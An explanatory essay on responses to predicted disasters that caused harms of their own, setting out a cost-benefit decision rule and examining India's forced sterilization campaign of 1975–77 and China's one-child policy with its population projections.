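# When responses to forecast catastrophes caused harms of their own

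## What it means for a response to a forecast to do harm

Governments, companies and international bodies often act on forecasts of disaster. Since the 1950s they have responded to predictions of famine, epidemics, nuclear accidents, military attack, damage to the ozone layer and, most recently, catastrophe from artificial intelligence. A forecast catastrophe here means a large disaster that somebody predicted and that had not happened, or had barely begun, when officials chose their response. Some of these responses prevented great harm, but others caused great harm themselves. In the mid-1970s, for example, India's government, fearing overpopulation, forced or pressured large numbers of people into sterilization.

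Doctors call harm that a treatment causes "iatrogenic", as when an antibiotic clears a patient's infection but sets off a dangerous allergic reaction. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, by the legal scholar Wiener (1998), applied the idea to governments that try to protect the public. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State and found that care had injured the patient in 3.7% of stays, and that 14% of those injuries were fatal. Some 72% of the injuries involved no error by a physician, so iatrogenic harm does not prove that a hospital or a government was negligent.

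"Backfire" is a narrower term than "harm" and applies only when a response raises the risk that officials meant it to lower. The surgeon Joseph Lister saw that his antiseptic dressings killed bacteria in a wound but also injured the tissue that fights infection. The dressings would have backfired if the tissue damage had caused more infection than the antiseptic prevented. Instead, deaths from infection after amputation fell from 45% to 15% in one hospital that Lister studied.

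An overcorrection is a response larger, harsher or longer than the evidence available at the time justified. The term is a judgment about the decision, while "iatrogenic harm" and "backfire" describe the results. A government can overcorrect without doing damage, and its response can do damage even if the decision was sensible.

### Four outcomes

How a response turned out depends on whether the disaster would have come if nobody had acted, and on whether the response left people better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. Neither can be observed directly, so both require a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the response. A forecast is called sound here if the disaster would have come without a response. There are then four possibilities, because a sound or unsound forecast can lead to a response that helps or harms.

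| | The response helped | The response harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound forecast** | The danger was real, and the response prevented or reduced it. | The danger was real, and the response made matters worse. |
| **Unsound forecast** | No disaster was coming, but the response did some good anyway. | No disaster was coming, and people paid or suffered for nothing. |

"Sound" here is a judgment made in hindsight, so a well-founded forecast may not count as sound. If a forecaster correctly gives each of many disasters a one-in-ten chance, about nine in ten of them won't happen.

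Successful prevention looks like a costly false alarm, because in both cases the public sees money spent and no disaster. This is called the preparedness paradox. For instance, after governments phased out the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, the worst of the predicted damage never came, and someone who knows only that could mistake the original warning for a false alarm. Defenders of useless measures can also cite the absence of a disaster as proof that the measures worked. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as measurements of the danger while it was still growing, or records of what happened in places that did little.

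### A rule for deciding

Precautions can themselves be dangerous, so the risks of taking one have to be weighed against the risks of going without it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argued that the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation even without proof that significant harm is likely, gives no guidance because every course, including inaction, creates some risk.

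Weather forecasters have long had a simple way to decide whether preparing is worth the cost. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather prediction, describes a version in which a user can either pay a cost C to prepare for bad weather or suffer a loss L if it strikes and they haven't prepared. The user should prepare whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C divided by L. If sandbags cost a hundredth of what a flood would destroy, they are worth buying whenever the chance of a flood is above 1%.

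That model assumes that preparation averts the whole loss and does no damage of its own. Without those two assumptions the rule becomes:

**Act if p × r × L > C + H**

Here p is the probability of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss the response would prevent, C the cost of the response and H the harm it does. C and H are easy to confuse. Wiener separated them by imagining an unlimited free supply of a medicine, which would still cause allergic reactions. Those reactions belong in H, while C covers the money and effort that could have gone to something else. All the terms need a common unit, and when some are deaths and others are dollars, the conversion is open to dispute.

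Suppose a government learns that there is a 10% chance of an epidemic that would do $1,000 million of damage. A vaccination campaign would prevent half the damage, cost $20 million and cause side effects worth $10 million. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.5 × $1,000 million, or $50 million, against $30 million of cost and harm. The government should therefore act, although fairly small changes in these figures would reverse that conclusion.

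| Invented case | p | H | p × r × L | C + H | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10% | $10m | $50m | $30m | Yes |
| Side effects four times as bad | 10% | $40m | $50m | $60m | No |
| Epidemic half as likely | 5% | $10m | $25m | $30m | No |

The campaign is worth it at any probability above 6% with the starting figures, or above 12% with the worse side effects. Smallpox vaccination in England followed this pattern. It became compulsory in 1853 and voluntary again in 1948, when, by Wiener's account, the vaccine was making more people ill than the nearly extinct virus. The disease had become rare, in good part because of the vaccine, while the side effects had not become worse.

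When a response backfires, r is negative. The left side of the rule then falls below zero, so no probability of disaster can justify the response, and a higher probability strengthens the case against it.

A response that passes the test is better than doing nothing, but another response may be better still. Suppose a smaller campaign would prevent 40% of the damage, cost $10 million and do $2 million of harm. Its net benefit would be $28 million, compared with $20 million for the full campaign. A government that knew these figures and still chose the full campaign would have overcorrected. Wiener rejected both "do no harm", which would forbid either campaign, and the opposite advice to ignore side effects and leave them to other agencies. He wrote that the aim should be the largest possible gap between the risk removed and the risk added.

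A decision that passes all these tests can still end badly. With the starting figures, there is a 90% chance that the epidemic never arrives and the government has lost $30 million for no visible return. An H of $10 million could also represent a 1% chance of a side effect that does $1,000 million of damage, as much as the epidemic itself. If that side effect occurs, the campaign is a disaster, even though the decision was reasonable given what officials knew. Conversely, a government that acts on a 2% chance of an epidemic makes a poor bet on these numbers but looks farsighted if the epidemic strikes.

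People who act on weather warnings every week can expect much of this luck to even out, but a government that faces one forecast catastrophe cannot, because it gets only one outcome. Stephenson (2025) derived formulas for the average and variance of the total loss from repeated decisions.

False alarms also make people less likely to heed later warnings, a harm that budgets rarely include. When Roulston and Smith (2004) added this effect to the weather model, they found that it can be better to hold back a warning until the probability is well above C/L.

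### Waiting, and what nobody can undo

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but it is often possible to wait for better evidence. Suppose, with the same invented epidemic, that a cheap study would show within six months whether it is coming, and that a campaign begun then would still prevent 40% of the damage. Acting at once costs $80 million on average: $30 million for the campaign and its side effects, plus a 10% chance of the $500 million in damage that it fails to prevent. Waiting costs nothing if the study rules the epidemic out and $630 million if it does not, for an average of $63 million. The government should therefore wait, even though acting now is better than never acting, which costs $100 million on average. If the delay cut the campaign's effect to 20%, however, waiting would cost $83 million on average, and acting at once would be better.

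The choice therefore depends heavily on whether officials can stop a response once it has started. If they could launch the campaign at once and cancel it the day a reassuring result arrived, after only $10 million of cost and harm, the average would be $62 million, slightly better than waiting. To get that advantage in practice, they need a review point, which is a date or event fixed in advance when they must either justify the response again or end it. A review point can't help people the response has already permanently harmed, so officials need stronger evidence before starting a response that could cause permanent harm.

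Disasters can also be permanent, which is a reason not to wait. Waiting is useful only while new evidence is coming and a later response would still work. A government that waits longer than that has in effect decided not to act, though it hasn't admitted it.

### Risk trade-offs

A single figure for H does not show what kind of harm it is or who bears it. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener address both questions in their 1995 book *Risk versus Risk*. They describe a risk trade-off as arising when action against a "target risk" creates or increases a "countervailing risk". The legal scholar Esty lists their four types of trade-off in a review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?* The types differ in whether the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

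In a risk offset, the side effect reduces the original gain. American fuel-economy rules made each mile cheaper to drive, so people drove more. A backfire is an offset larger than the gain. Risk substitution exposes the same people to a different danger. Putting less chlorine in drinking water reduces cancer but increases waterborne disease, and the book's chapter on the subject concluded that the disease would probably outweigh the benefit. Risk transfer moves a danger to other people, as when a well-organized town blocks an incinerator and it is built in a town with less influence. Risk transformation changes both the danger and the victims. Police who chase a suspect may prevent a crime, but in California in 1994 such chases killed 39 people, 12 of them bystanders.

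Comparing the total lives saved and lost is not enough to judge a response, as airbags show. According to US government figures that Wiener cites, by 1997 driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both saved more people than they killed, but the passenger-side margin was much smaller, and the victims were children. The best solution was an airbag that would save more adults and kill fewer children. Graham and Wiener called such improvements "risk-superior".

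Officials overlook countervailing risks partly because each agency answers for its own target, and harm outside its remit is the responsibility of another agency or of no one. Wiener later wrote that people live in a "multi-risk world" but tend to deal with one hazard at a time. *Risk versus Risk* also describes an "omitted voice": the people who bear the side effects are often scattered, poor or outside the agency's jurisdiction, and have no part in the decision. Similarly, the Harvard study found higher rates of injury from treatment among uninsured patients and in hospitals in poor minority neighborhoods.

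Critics of trade-off analysis, such as Rascoff and Revesz in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, say that it counts the unplanned harms of regulations but not their unplanned benefits. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which regulators aimed at air pollution, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who looks only for side harms will find too many reasons not to act. The objection is sound, so the rule must change to make H a net figure. H can then be negative, which is how a response to an unsound forecast can still do good.

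### "It will backfire" as a stock argument

The claim that a reform will achieve the opposite of its purpose is much older than risk analysis. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, the economist Hirschman (1988) named it the perversity thesis. He traced it from Edmund Burke's attack on the French Revolution, through the campaign against England's Poor Laws, to Charles Murray's 1984 book against American welfare programs, in which Murray wrote, "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead." The thesis appeals to opponents of a reform because they can praise its goal and condemn the measure without the tedious work of comparing its drawbacks and benefits.

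Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but thought they were much rarer than their popularity in debate suggests. More often, a side effect shrinks a gain without reversing it. He noted that seatbelts may make some drivers careless but are quite unlikely to increase the total number of fatal accidents. He also expected few true reversals because policy mostly proceeds by small, repeated steps, so officials can notice a perverse result and correct it. This reason is weaker for forecast catastrophes, because the response is often large, hurried and unprecedented, and it may be too late to correct it once the results are known.

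Reformers also have a stock argument. A review of Hirschman's 1991 book on the subject, in the magazine Chronicles, describes the "imminent danger" argument, which holds that reform is the only way to avert a disaster close at hand. The review adds that this is sometimes true. Every forecast catastrophe invites that argument, so an argument's familiarity is no more reason to doubt opponents of reform than to doubt reformers.

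Claims that a response did harm have to be checked against the evidence. Hirschman examined a 1936 Colombian law that was meant to turn tenant farmers into owners. Most local accounts held that it had backfired because landowners evicted their tenants to escape it. After going through the historical record, he concluded that the law had produced a number of useful results and that its bad reputation was undeserved.

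To show that a response backfired, a critic must show that the risk it targeted rose above what it would have been without the response, not merely above last year's level. Wiener noted that the risk to workers who strip asbestos from buildings counts against the cleanup only to the extent that it exceeds the risk of the jobs they would otherwise have held. A critic must also account for how severe the danger already was. Very sick patients receive the most dangerous treatments and often die regardless, so the Harvard researchers allowed for how ill each patient had been. Governments, too, may take their harshest measures where the danger is greatest, and a simple comparison of places that acted with places that did not will then make the measures look worse than they were. A convincing case that the Colombian law backfired would have needed to show that evictions began after the law was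 in prospect, occurred on the kind of estate it covered, and outnumbered the tenants who gained.

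## Population forecasts and forced sterilization in India, 1951–1977

India's 1951 census, the first since independence, found about 357 million people. R. A. Gopalaswami, the official who ran it, forecast a population of 520 million by 1981, more than he thought the country's farms could feed. TIME's *Improvident Maternity*, a news report on the census, described his solution as contraception and no more than three children per couple. At the time, more than 40% of recorded births were to parents who already had three children.

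Gopalaswami's fear of famine rested on an estimate of how much grain India could ever grow. According to *R. A. Gopalaswami's 1951 Census Report Revisited* (Vijayanunni, 2000), farmers were producing about 70 million tons a year, and Gopalaswami thought they could reach 94 million at most. He expected food supplies to keep up only until the population reached 450 million. He calculated that India could level off at that number by 1969 if fourth and later births fell below 5% of all births within 15 years.

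Gopalaswami underestimated both population growth and how much food India could grow. The 1981 census counted about 683 million people, 31% more than he had forecast. India had passed his figure of 520 million more than a decade early. In *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, the historian Prakash cites a 1970 report by the Ford Foundation, an American charity, that put the population at 540 million. Planners continued to underestimate growth, as *India's Quest for Population Stabilisation* noted in 1989. But the forecast famine did not come, because new varieties of wheat and rice helped to raise the harvest to about 200 million tons by 2000, far above the maximum he had thought possible. Hunger still remained common. Vijayanunni, who held Gopalaswami's old post in the 1990s, cites a UNICEF estimate that 53% of Indian children under four were malnourished.

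A much more famous forecast came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies. His book *The Population Bomb* (1968) said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. No such rise occurred. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* cites an estimate by the economist Stephen Devereux that famines killed four to five million people in that decade, with most of the deaths due to war. Ehrlich later complained that critics treated his "scenarios" as predictions. The book did call the scenarios possibilities, but it did not qualify its statement about the 1970s, and in 1970 he told CBS News that the planet's capacity to support humanity would break down within 15 years.

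### Targets and payments before 1975

Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru announced a national family-planning program in 1951, the first policy in the world meant to limit a population. At first, its clinics offered advice and contraceptives, with little success. Gopalaswami, who had moved to the state government of Madras, came to believe that the government should rely on sterilization for most of the population. Sreenivas (2021), in *Reproductive Politics and the Making of Modern India*, quotes his view that contraceptives suited people "who can be largely left to themselves", by which he seems to have meant the middle class. Madras became the first state to pay for sterilizations, giving 30 rupees to the patient and 10 to a "motivator" who brought the patient in.

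In the mid-1960s the central government began setting targets for the states. It had high hopes for the intrauterine device (IUD), and medical staff fitted about 800,000 in the first year. Many of the staff were poorly trained and offered little follow-up care. Women suffered pain and heavy bleeding, and from 1967 they refused IUDs in large numbers.

From 1966 the government also paid the states 30 rupees for each vasectomy and 40 for each tubectomy (the sterilization of a woman), to divide among patients, staff and motivators. Numbers rose quickly where people were destitute. In Bihar, during a famine, the number of people who came forward for an IUD or an operation doubled in a year to 200,000. From 1970 officials also ran large, festive vasectomy camps, and staff at one in Kerala performed more than 63,000 operations in July 1971. When the government ran short of money and cut the payments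 in the mid-1970s, operations fell sharply, which suggests that many men had come for the money.

Kerala and Mysore began denying maternity leave to government employees with three or more children. Sripati Chandrasekhar, who became health minister in 1967, wanted to make sterilization compulsory for every man with more than three children, but the cabinet refused. Prakash concludes that the program was coercive well before 1975, because poor people could hardly refuse a payment during a famine or defy a local landowner who had become a motivator.

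### How the campaign worked

In June 1975 a court found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, endangering her position. On June 25 she declared a state of emergency, known in India as the Emergency. Her government censored the press, banned strikes and public meetings and, by Amnesty International's estimate, jailed 140,000 people without trial. Her son Sanjay held no government post but became the driving force behind family planning. In April 1976 the central government announced that states could make sterilization compulsory if they thought it necessary.

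No compulsory sterilization law ever took effect, and the government ran the campaign through its ordinary administration. *Coercive Policies and the Persistence of Violence* (Singh and Vincent, 2026) describes how the central government gave each state a quota and decided to allocate aid according to results. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) found that several states then raised their quotas before passing them down. Teachers, health workers and, in some states, police officers and tax collectors received personal quotas, often weekly. Those who fell short could lose pay, promotion or their jobs, and many came under pressure to be sterilized themselves.

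These employees then put pressure on the public. Officials demanded a sterilization certificate from people who wanted housing, irrigation water, a ration card or treatment at a public hospital. One schoolteacher in Delhi announced that students would fail their exams if their parents did not hand over certificates. A certificate for somebody else's operation was often enough, so middlemen began to buy and sell them. Drawing on the anthropologist Emma Tarlo's research in Delhi, Sreenivas explains that people with money or authority could find someone poorer to have the operation, so the burden fell on those who had neither.

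The operations took place in public hospitals and temporary camps. Staff preferred vasectomies because a surgeon could finish one in 15 minutes under local anesthetic. Where threats and payments failed, police used force, including weapons and tear gas, and officials took men of all ages to the camps against their will.

Government figures show 8.3 million sterilizations in 1976–77. Of these, 6.2 million were vasectomies, up from about 1.5 million the year before. There were 1.7 million operations in September 1976 alone. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025), an answer to a question in parliament, gives a slightly lower total of 8.13 million, in part because its count for one state stops a month early. Its figures come from the Shah Commission, the official inquiry that the next government set up in 1977. They show that some states carried out several times as many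 sterilizations as the central government had asked for.

| State or territory, 1976–77 | Target | Operations | Operations as % of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Tamil Nadu | 500,000 | 569,756 | 114% |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |

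Officials pursued a proxy target, the number of operations, instead of the real aim of fewer births. An operation on a man of 60 counted as much as one on a man of 25. The commission received reports of 110,701 forced operations on people the program's own rules excluded because they were unmarried, were over 55 or had fewer than two children.

Gandhi called an election in January 1977 and lost it in March. Her party did worst in the states where the campaign had been most intense. The following year, sterilizations fell to fewer than a million, far below the level before the Emergency, and women made up more than 80% of the patients. Part of that fall may have occurred because the campaign had sterilized people who would otherwise have had the operation later. Still, officials had discredited vasectomy, the simpler and safer operation, and later governments relied mainly on sterilizing women.

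### The number of deaths

Published death tolls differ slightly, although they all come from the Shah Commission. The Ministry of Home Affairs gives 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization, while *Understanding the Paradox of Primary Health Care Use* (Sur, 2021) gives 1,778 complaints of deaths. The difference is probably an addition or copying error, and the ministry's figure is safer to cite. Pelras and Renk give 1,690, perhaps because they worked mainly with the larger states.

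All three are counts of reported deaths. They may include some that surgery did not cause, and they leave out deaths that families never reported. The ministry's table covers two financial years, in which about 10.8 million operations took place, so 1,774 deaths would be about one for every 6,000 operations. Many of the patients exposed to that risk had not wanted the operation.

### Who and what drove it

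Indian planners believed in the campaign and had already built almost everything it needed, including the targets, payments, motivators and camps. In the 1960s the planning minister, Asoka Mehta, called population growth "the enemy at the gate" and said that some people would get hurt in the war against it. But all this had been in place for years without producing close to eight million operations in a year.

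The suspension of civil liberties removed the obstacles to compulsory sterilization. An elected cabinet had rejected compulsion in the 1960s, but by 1976 opponents were in jail and newspapers could not report abuses. Even under the Emergency, sterilizations surged only after Sanjay Gandhi took up the cause in February 1976 and the central government endorsed compulsion in April. In the financial year 1975–76, most of which fell under the Emergency, the states performed 2.6 million operations, slightly above their combined target but fewer than in 1972–73.

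Geographic evidence also suggests the influence of Sanjay Gandhi, who toured districts and pressed local officials for results. Sur cites a 1979 study by Davidson Gwatkin, who found that a state's distance from New Delhi could by itself account for two-thirds of the variation in sterilization performance. Distance had not mattered before. The pattern is consistent with Gandhi's personal pressure being decisive, although any pressure from the capital might have been stronger in nearby states.

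Foreign money was a minor factor. The World Bank provided $66 million between 1972 and 1980, and Sreenivas writes that foreign funds never exceeded 10% of India's health budget. Foreign ideas mattered more. In 1954 the Bank's president asked Frank Notestein, a demographer at Princeton, to explain why population growth held back poor economies. According to Gulati (2026), in *Emergency! Emergency!*, an article in a Princeton student magazine, Notestein replied that there was not enough evidence that it did. He then organized a study to find such evidence. The study projected India's income under three rates of population growth. After it was published in 1958, it strongly influenced Indian policymakers. During the sterilization campaign, Robert McNamara, then the Bank's president, said that "at long last" India was dealing effectively with its population problem.

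American food aid had its greatest effect on Indian population policy in the mid-1960s, when the monsoon failed and millions of Indians faced starvation. President Lyndon Johnson tied grain shipments to action on population and discussed the matter with Indira Gandhi in 1966. Prakash notes that no record of their conversations exists, but Johnson reported that the Indians had agreed that food and population were linked, and payments for IUDs and sterilizations began the same year. Gandhi needed little persuading, since she had already pressed for payments to women who accepted IUDs when she was information minister in the previous government. Food aid helps to explain these payments, but it does not explain the use of force in 1976, when India's dependence on imported food was falling quickly and the United States had much less leverage.

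### Did *The Population Bomb* cause the campaign?

Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* is very unlikely to have been a main cause of forced sterilization in India, though his critics often blame it. When the book appeared in May 1968, India already had targets, payments, mobile vasectomy camps and a health minister who favored compulsion. Few people noticed the book at first, and it became a bestseller only in 1970, after Ehrlich appeared on American television. Its opening scene describes a taxi ride through Delhi in 1966, when Indian officials were already talking of a war on population. Prakash and Sreenivas treat the book as an expression of Western alarm, and they trace the campaign to Indian planners and foreign advisers who had been working since the 1950s.

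It is harder to rule out that the book made foreigners more willing to fund or excuse coercive programs. Ehrlich argued that the United States should press other governments to launch vasectomy campaigns. Smithsonian magazine describes his statements as part of a wave of alarm in which the World Bank and other organizations funded birth control in poor countries. He did not call for brutality and denied responsibility for it. Showing that he influenced the campaign would require evidence that officials in Delhi or Washington acted differently because of him.

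After Ehrlich died in March 2026, Nater (2026) answered his critics in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* on behalf of Population Connection, an advocacy group he had helped found. She concedes that the book promoted coercion in case voluntary methods failed, as Ehrlich expected them to, and she leaves open whether it inspired the Indian campaign. She defends his broader warning by arguing that modern farming fed the growing population in ways that damaged forests, water and the climate. If she is right, the world avoided famine partly by accepting other risks. That is a reason to judge Ehrlich's forecast less harshly, but it does not excuse forced sterilization, and Nater does not claim it does.

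### The decision in 1976

Gopalaswami's fear was reasonable in 1951, when nobody knew that harvests would more than double, and the droughts of the mid-1960s made it seem more so. But by 1976 harvests had risen steeply. The government could still argue that slower population growth would reduce poverty, but could no longer argue that mass starvation was close. Its own health minister, Karan Singh, had told a world conference in 1974 that development was the best contraceptive.

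Officials also knew a good deal about the likely harm. The IUD program had collapsed within a few years because staff had rushed and ignored complications. Vasectomies were in practice permanent, because Indian surgeons did not then perform reversals. Yet the government tripled the number of operations in a year, set no date for reviewing the results, and silenced the newspapers and opponents who might have reported problems. Given what officials knew at the time, this was an overcorrection, regardless of its later effects.

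### Effects on births

The campaign was meant to reduce births, and economists have only recently tested whether it did. Singh and Vincent used a 1986–87 survey of 54,044 households to study couples who already had children in 1976. On average, couples in districts where sterilizations had risen fastest did not go on to have fewer children than couples in other districts of the same state. Some families, especially those without a son, had slightly more children, though this increase did not appear in every version of the analysis. Families without a son may have hurried to have one in case the campaign returned.

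The eight million sterilizations may still have prevented some births. The survey recorded only children who were still alive and living at home, and a comparison of districts cannot detect a fall common to all of them. The result also depends on how the campaign is measured. Singh and Vincent mainly used the growth in sterilizations over the previous year, but when they used the share of couples sterilized in 1976–77, the estimates suggested fewer births. Even so, the effect could have been small, because the average vasectomy patient was about 35 and many already had as many children as they wanted. A small effect would make r, the share of the loss that a response prevents, close to zero in the decision rule given earlier.

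### Effects on trust in medicine

In 2002, during a polio outbreak in northern India, some parents refused oral vaccine for their children because they had heard the government was using it to sterilize them. Pelras and Renk tested whether the Emergency had put people off vaccines more generally. They used a 1982 survey of rural mothers and measured coercion by how far each state had exceeded its sterilization target. They compared children born after April 1976 with their older siblings and, separately, with older children in the same village. Comparing siblings removes the effect of family characteristics that stay the same, such as religion or distance from a clinic.

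In a state that had performed twice its target number of sterilizations, children born after the campaign began were 17% less likely to have had any vaccine than they would have been in a state that had only met its target, and 34% less likely to have had the triple vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The analysis covers only 16 states, and after a statistical correction for that small number, only the 17% figure is significant at the usual 5% level. Even that figure depends on the assumption, which Pelras and Renk could not check, that coercion did not change the age at which children got their first vaccine.

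Sur looked for effects some 40 years later, using a national survey from 2015–16. Most Indian households pay for private treatment, often from people without medical qualifications, even where a public hospital offers qualified doctors for free. Sur found that private treatment was more common in states where the campaign had been most intense. Use of public health care was 18.6 percentage points lower with an average level of excess sterilizations than it would have been with none. This effect is very large, since average use across the whole sample was 44.2%. In another survey, people in the same states had less confidence in government doctors and more in private ones.

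States that sterilized more people may have differed in other ways, so Sur used distance from New Delhi as an instrument, meaning something that affected how hard the campaign hit a state but has no other connection with health care today. Sur found that distance was unrelated to a state's earlier sterilizations, its population in 1971, its income and its past support for Gandhi's party. These checks help, but with so few states they can easily miss a real difference. In Pelras and Renk's survey, mothers in the high-coercion states had less schooling and were less likely to be able to read, and their villages were slightly farther from health services. Such differences could lead people to avoid public hospitals even if the campaign had never happened. Sur also compared constituencies by how many votes Gandhi's party lost in 1977 and got a consistent result, but voters had other reasons to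 turn against her.

Pelras and Renk's design is stronger than Sur's, because a permanent difference between north and south cannot explain why younger siblings missed vaccines that older ones had received. Distrust probably reduced vaccination in the years after the campaign, but Sur's figure for 2015 is much less certain.

### Effects on violence

Singh and Vincent also reported an increase in violent crime that nobody had predicted. They collected police records from 1972 to 2013 for 199 of India's roughly 360 districts, and compared the districts where sterilizations had risen by more than the median (the high-coercion districts) with the rest. After 1976, annual murders per million people rose by about eight more in the high-coercion districts than in the others, a difference equal to 17% of the average rate over the whole period. Annual reported rapes per million rose by about seven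 more, or 33%. The difference in murders lasted until 2006. Singh and Vincent suggest that humiliation and threats to men's standing made some communities more violent, and that the change passed to younger people, since most of the people police later arrested had been children in 1976 or not yet born.

This method assumes that crime in the two groups of districts would have changed by the same amount without the campaign (parallel trends). Singh and Vincent found no sign that murder or rape was already diverging, but their records begin in 1972, so they could check only four years, which is little support for a claim about the next thirty. The high-coercion districts also had lower literacy and more people from the lowest castes, so crime there could have changed differently for other reasons. When Singh and Vincent allowed districts with different starting conditions to have different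 crime trends, the estimates for both crimes remained positive.

The result for murder is more convincing, because police are less likely to miss a murder and because the result held when larger districts were given more weight. In that test, the increase in rape was smaller and less certain. The increase in rape was also concentrated in states with more police per person, so part of it may reflect better recording of the crime.

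Peru's government later forcibly sterilized about 270,000 poor indigenous women between 1996 and 2000, according to a figure cited by Pelras and Renk. Singh and Vincent cite both Pelras and Renk's work and a 2025 study of the Peruvian campaign by León-Ciliotta and colleagues as evidence that forced sterilization can have lasting effects on health care use, vaccination and children's health.

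## China's one-child policy and the projection behind it, 1978–2021

China's government also used coercion to limit births, and for far longer than India's did. It made birth limits compulsory in the early 1970s, and in 1980 it told most couples to stop at one child. The one-child rule lasted until 2015, with a growing list of exceptions, and the government ended its last birth limits in 2021. Officials justified the policy partly by a projection that China would otherwise have more than four billion people by 2080.

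### Song Jian's projection

The projection came from a group led by Song Jian, a missile scientist who worked in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system toward a target. In 1978 he attended a congress on the subject in Helsinki. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, quoted in *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation*, an essay on how far Western scientists shaped the policy, wrote that the congress was full of "messianic fervour" about solving the world's problems with control science. She also linked the congress to the Club of Rome, a think tank. The Club's best-known report, *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), had used a computer model to argue that growth in population and industry would run up against the planet's limits within about a century.

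Song's group first projected that China would have 4.3 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each for a hundred years, according to *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018). A population roughly replaces itself when women have 2.1 children each, so at three children per woman, each generation is about 1.4 times as large as the last. A century spans between three and four generations, which multiplies the population by three or four. China had just under a billion people in 1980, and many were young and had yet to start families, which pushed the projected total higher.

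The group then decided that China's ideal population in about 2080 was 700 million or less, well below the 1.008 billion counted in the 1982 census, and calculated the birth rate needed to reach it by then. Two children per woman would be too many; the rate had to be close to one, as Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) explain in *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*. The one-child limit therefore depended on the choice of 700 million, which they regard as pseudoscience.

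### What the projection left out

By the time Song's group published its figures, Chinese fertility had fallen below the level the group assumed would last until 2080. The total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have in her lifetime at a single year's birth rates, fell from nearly six in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. The main cause was a campaign called "later, longer, fewer", which required late marriage, gaps of at least four years between births, and no more than two children in cities or three in the countryside.

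Song's figure of three children per woman came from a 1975 survey. Better data later showed that the rate that year was about 3.6, so fertility had dropped even faster than he thought. In 1985 Song and a co-author wrote in a footnote that the difference "has no effect for population projection". But with his own method, using 3.6 instead of three would nearly double the projected population for 2080.

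People tend to have fewer children when more children survive, when women have more schooling and when families move to cities. Wang and colleagues point out that China had made large gains in health and female literacy before the one-child policy began. A longtime critic of the policy, writing in the Taipei Times (2023), estimated that China's population would have peaked at about 1.6 billion without any official limits.

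The leaders had reason to expect more births. The large generation born after the famine of 1959–61 was about to reach childbearing age, so births would rise even if each woman had no more children than before. But milder limits could probably have met the government's own target of 1.2 billion people in 2000. In 1979 Liang Zhongtang, a critic inside the system, proposed a two-child limit with late marriage and long gaps between births. *The True History of China's Disastrous One-Child Policy* (Whyte, 2015) cites a study from soon after the policy's launch which found that such a limit would have been enough. Even with the one-child policy, China missed the target, reaching about 1.25 billion. The leaders could see in 1980 that fertility had halved in ten years, so choosing the harsher option without trying the milder one for longer was an overcorrection on the evidence they had.

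### How much Song mattered

In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003), Greenhalgh traced two ideas to the Club of Rome's work: that China faced a population crisis, and that a one-child limit was the only solution. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argued that Song's standing as an elite defense scientist gave him the confidence to alter the Club's methods "boldly and arbitrarily" and helped him persuade China's leaders that they had no alternative. By her account, his numbers also broke a political deadlock over population control.

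Other scholars reject the claim that Song "hijacked" the decision. The encyclopedia article *One-child policy* lists among them Liang, who had been present at discussions of the policy in Chengdu. It also quotes Wang and co-authors, who wrote that the idea "came from leaders within the Party, not from scientists". Whyte, Wang and Cai say that leaders first thought of a one-child limit in 1978, and Song's projections gave it a scientific rationale only after 1979. They stress the role of Chen Muhua, the official in charge of tightening birth control, but add that the record of the decision is still unclear.

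The dates suggest that the leaders did not get the idea from Song. They wanted income per person to rise quickly, and fewer births would help. But Song may still have affected the choice between one child and two, because a goal of 700 million people ruled out a two-child limit, while the official target for 2000 did not. Historians would need records of the leaders' discussions to settle the matter, and those remain secret.

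### The claim of 400 million averted births

Chinese officials long said that their birth limits had prevented 400 million births. The number grew out of a study that the government's birth-planning agency sponsored in the late 1990s. Its researchers used the crude birth rate, the number of births a year per 1,000 people. The official rate fell from 37.0 in 1950 to 33.4 in 1970, or 0.18 a year. Extending that straight line to 1998 gives a rate of 28.4. The actual rate that year was 15.6, according to *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, a news report in Science (Hvistendahl, 2017).

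In 1998, when China had about 1.23 billion people, the gap of 12.8 births per 1,000 people amounted to nearly 16 million births. The agency's researchers added up the gaps since 1970 and got 338 million. In 2006 the minister in charge claimed 400 million by the end of 2005. Three years later a vice minister repeated that number at the Copenhagen climate conference, but gave 1980 as the starting date. This change credited the one-child policy with everything that the previous ten years of birth limits had achieved.

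A straight line fit China's birth rate poorly before 1970, because famine and recovery had sent the rate down to 18.2 per 1,000 people in 1961 and up to 43.4 in 1963. It also predicted later years poorly. Whyte, Wang and Cai looked at 16 countries that had birth rates similar to China's in 1970 but no compulsory limits on births. Their average rate had fallen to about 22 by 1998. Measured against that average, the gap for 1998 shrinks to 6.4 per 1,000 people, or about 8 million births, half the official figure.

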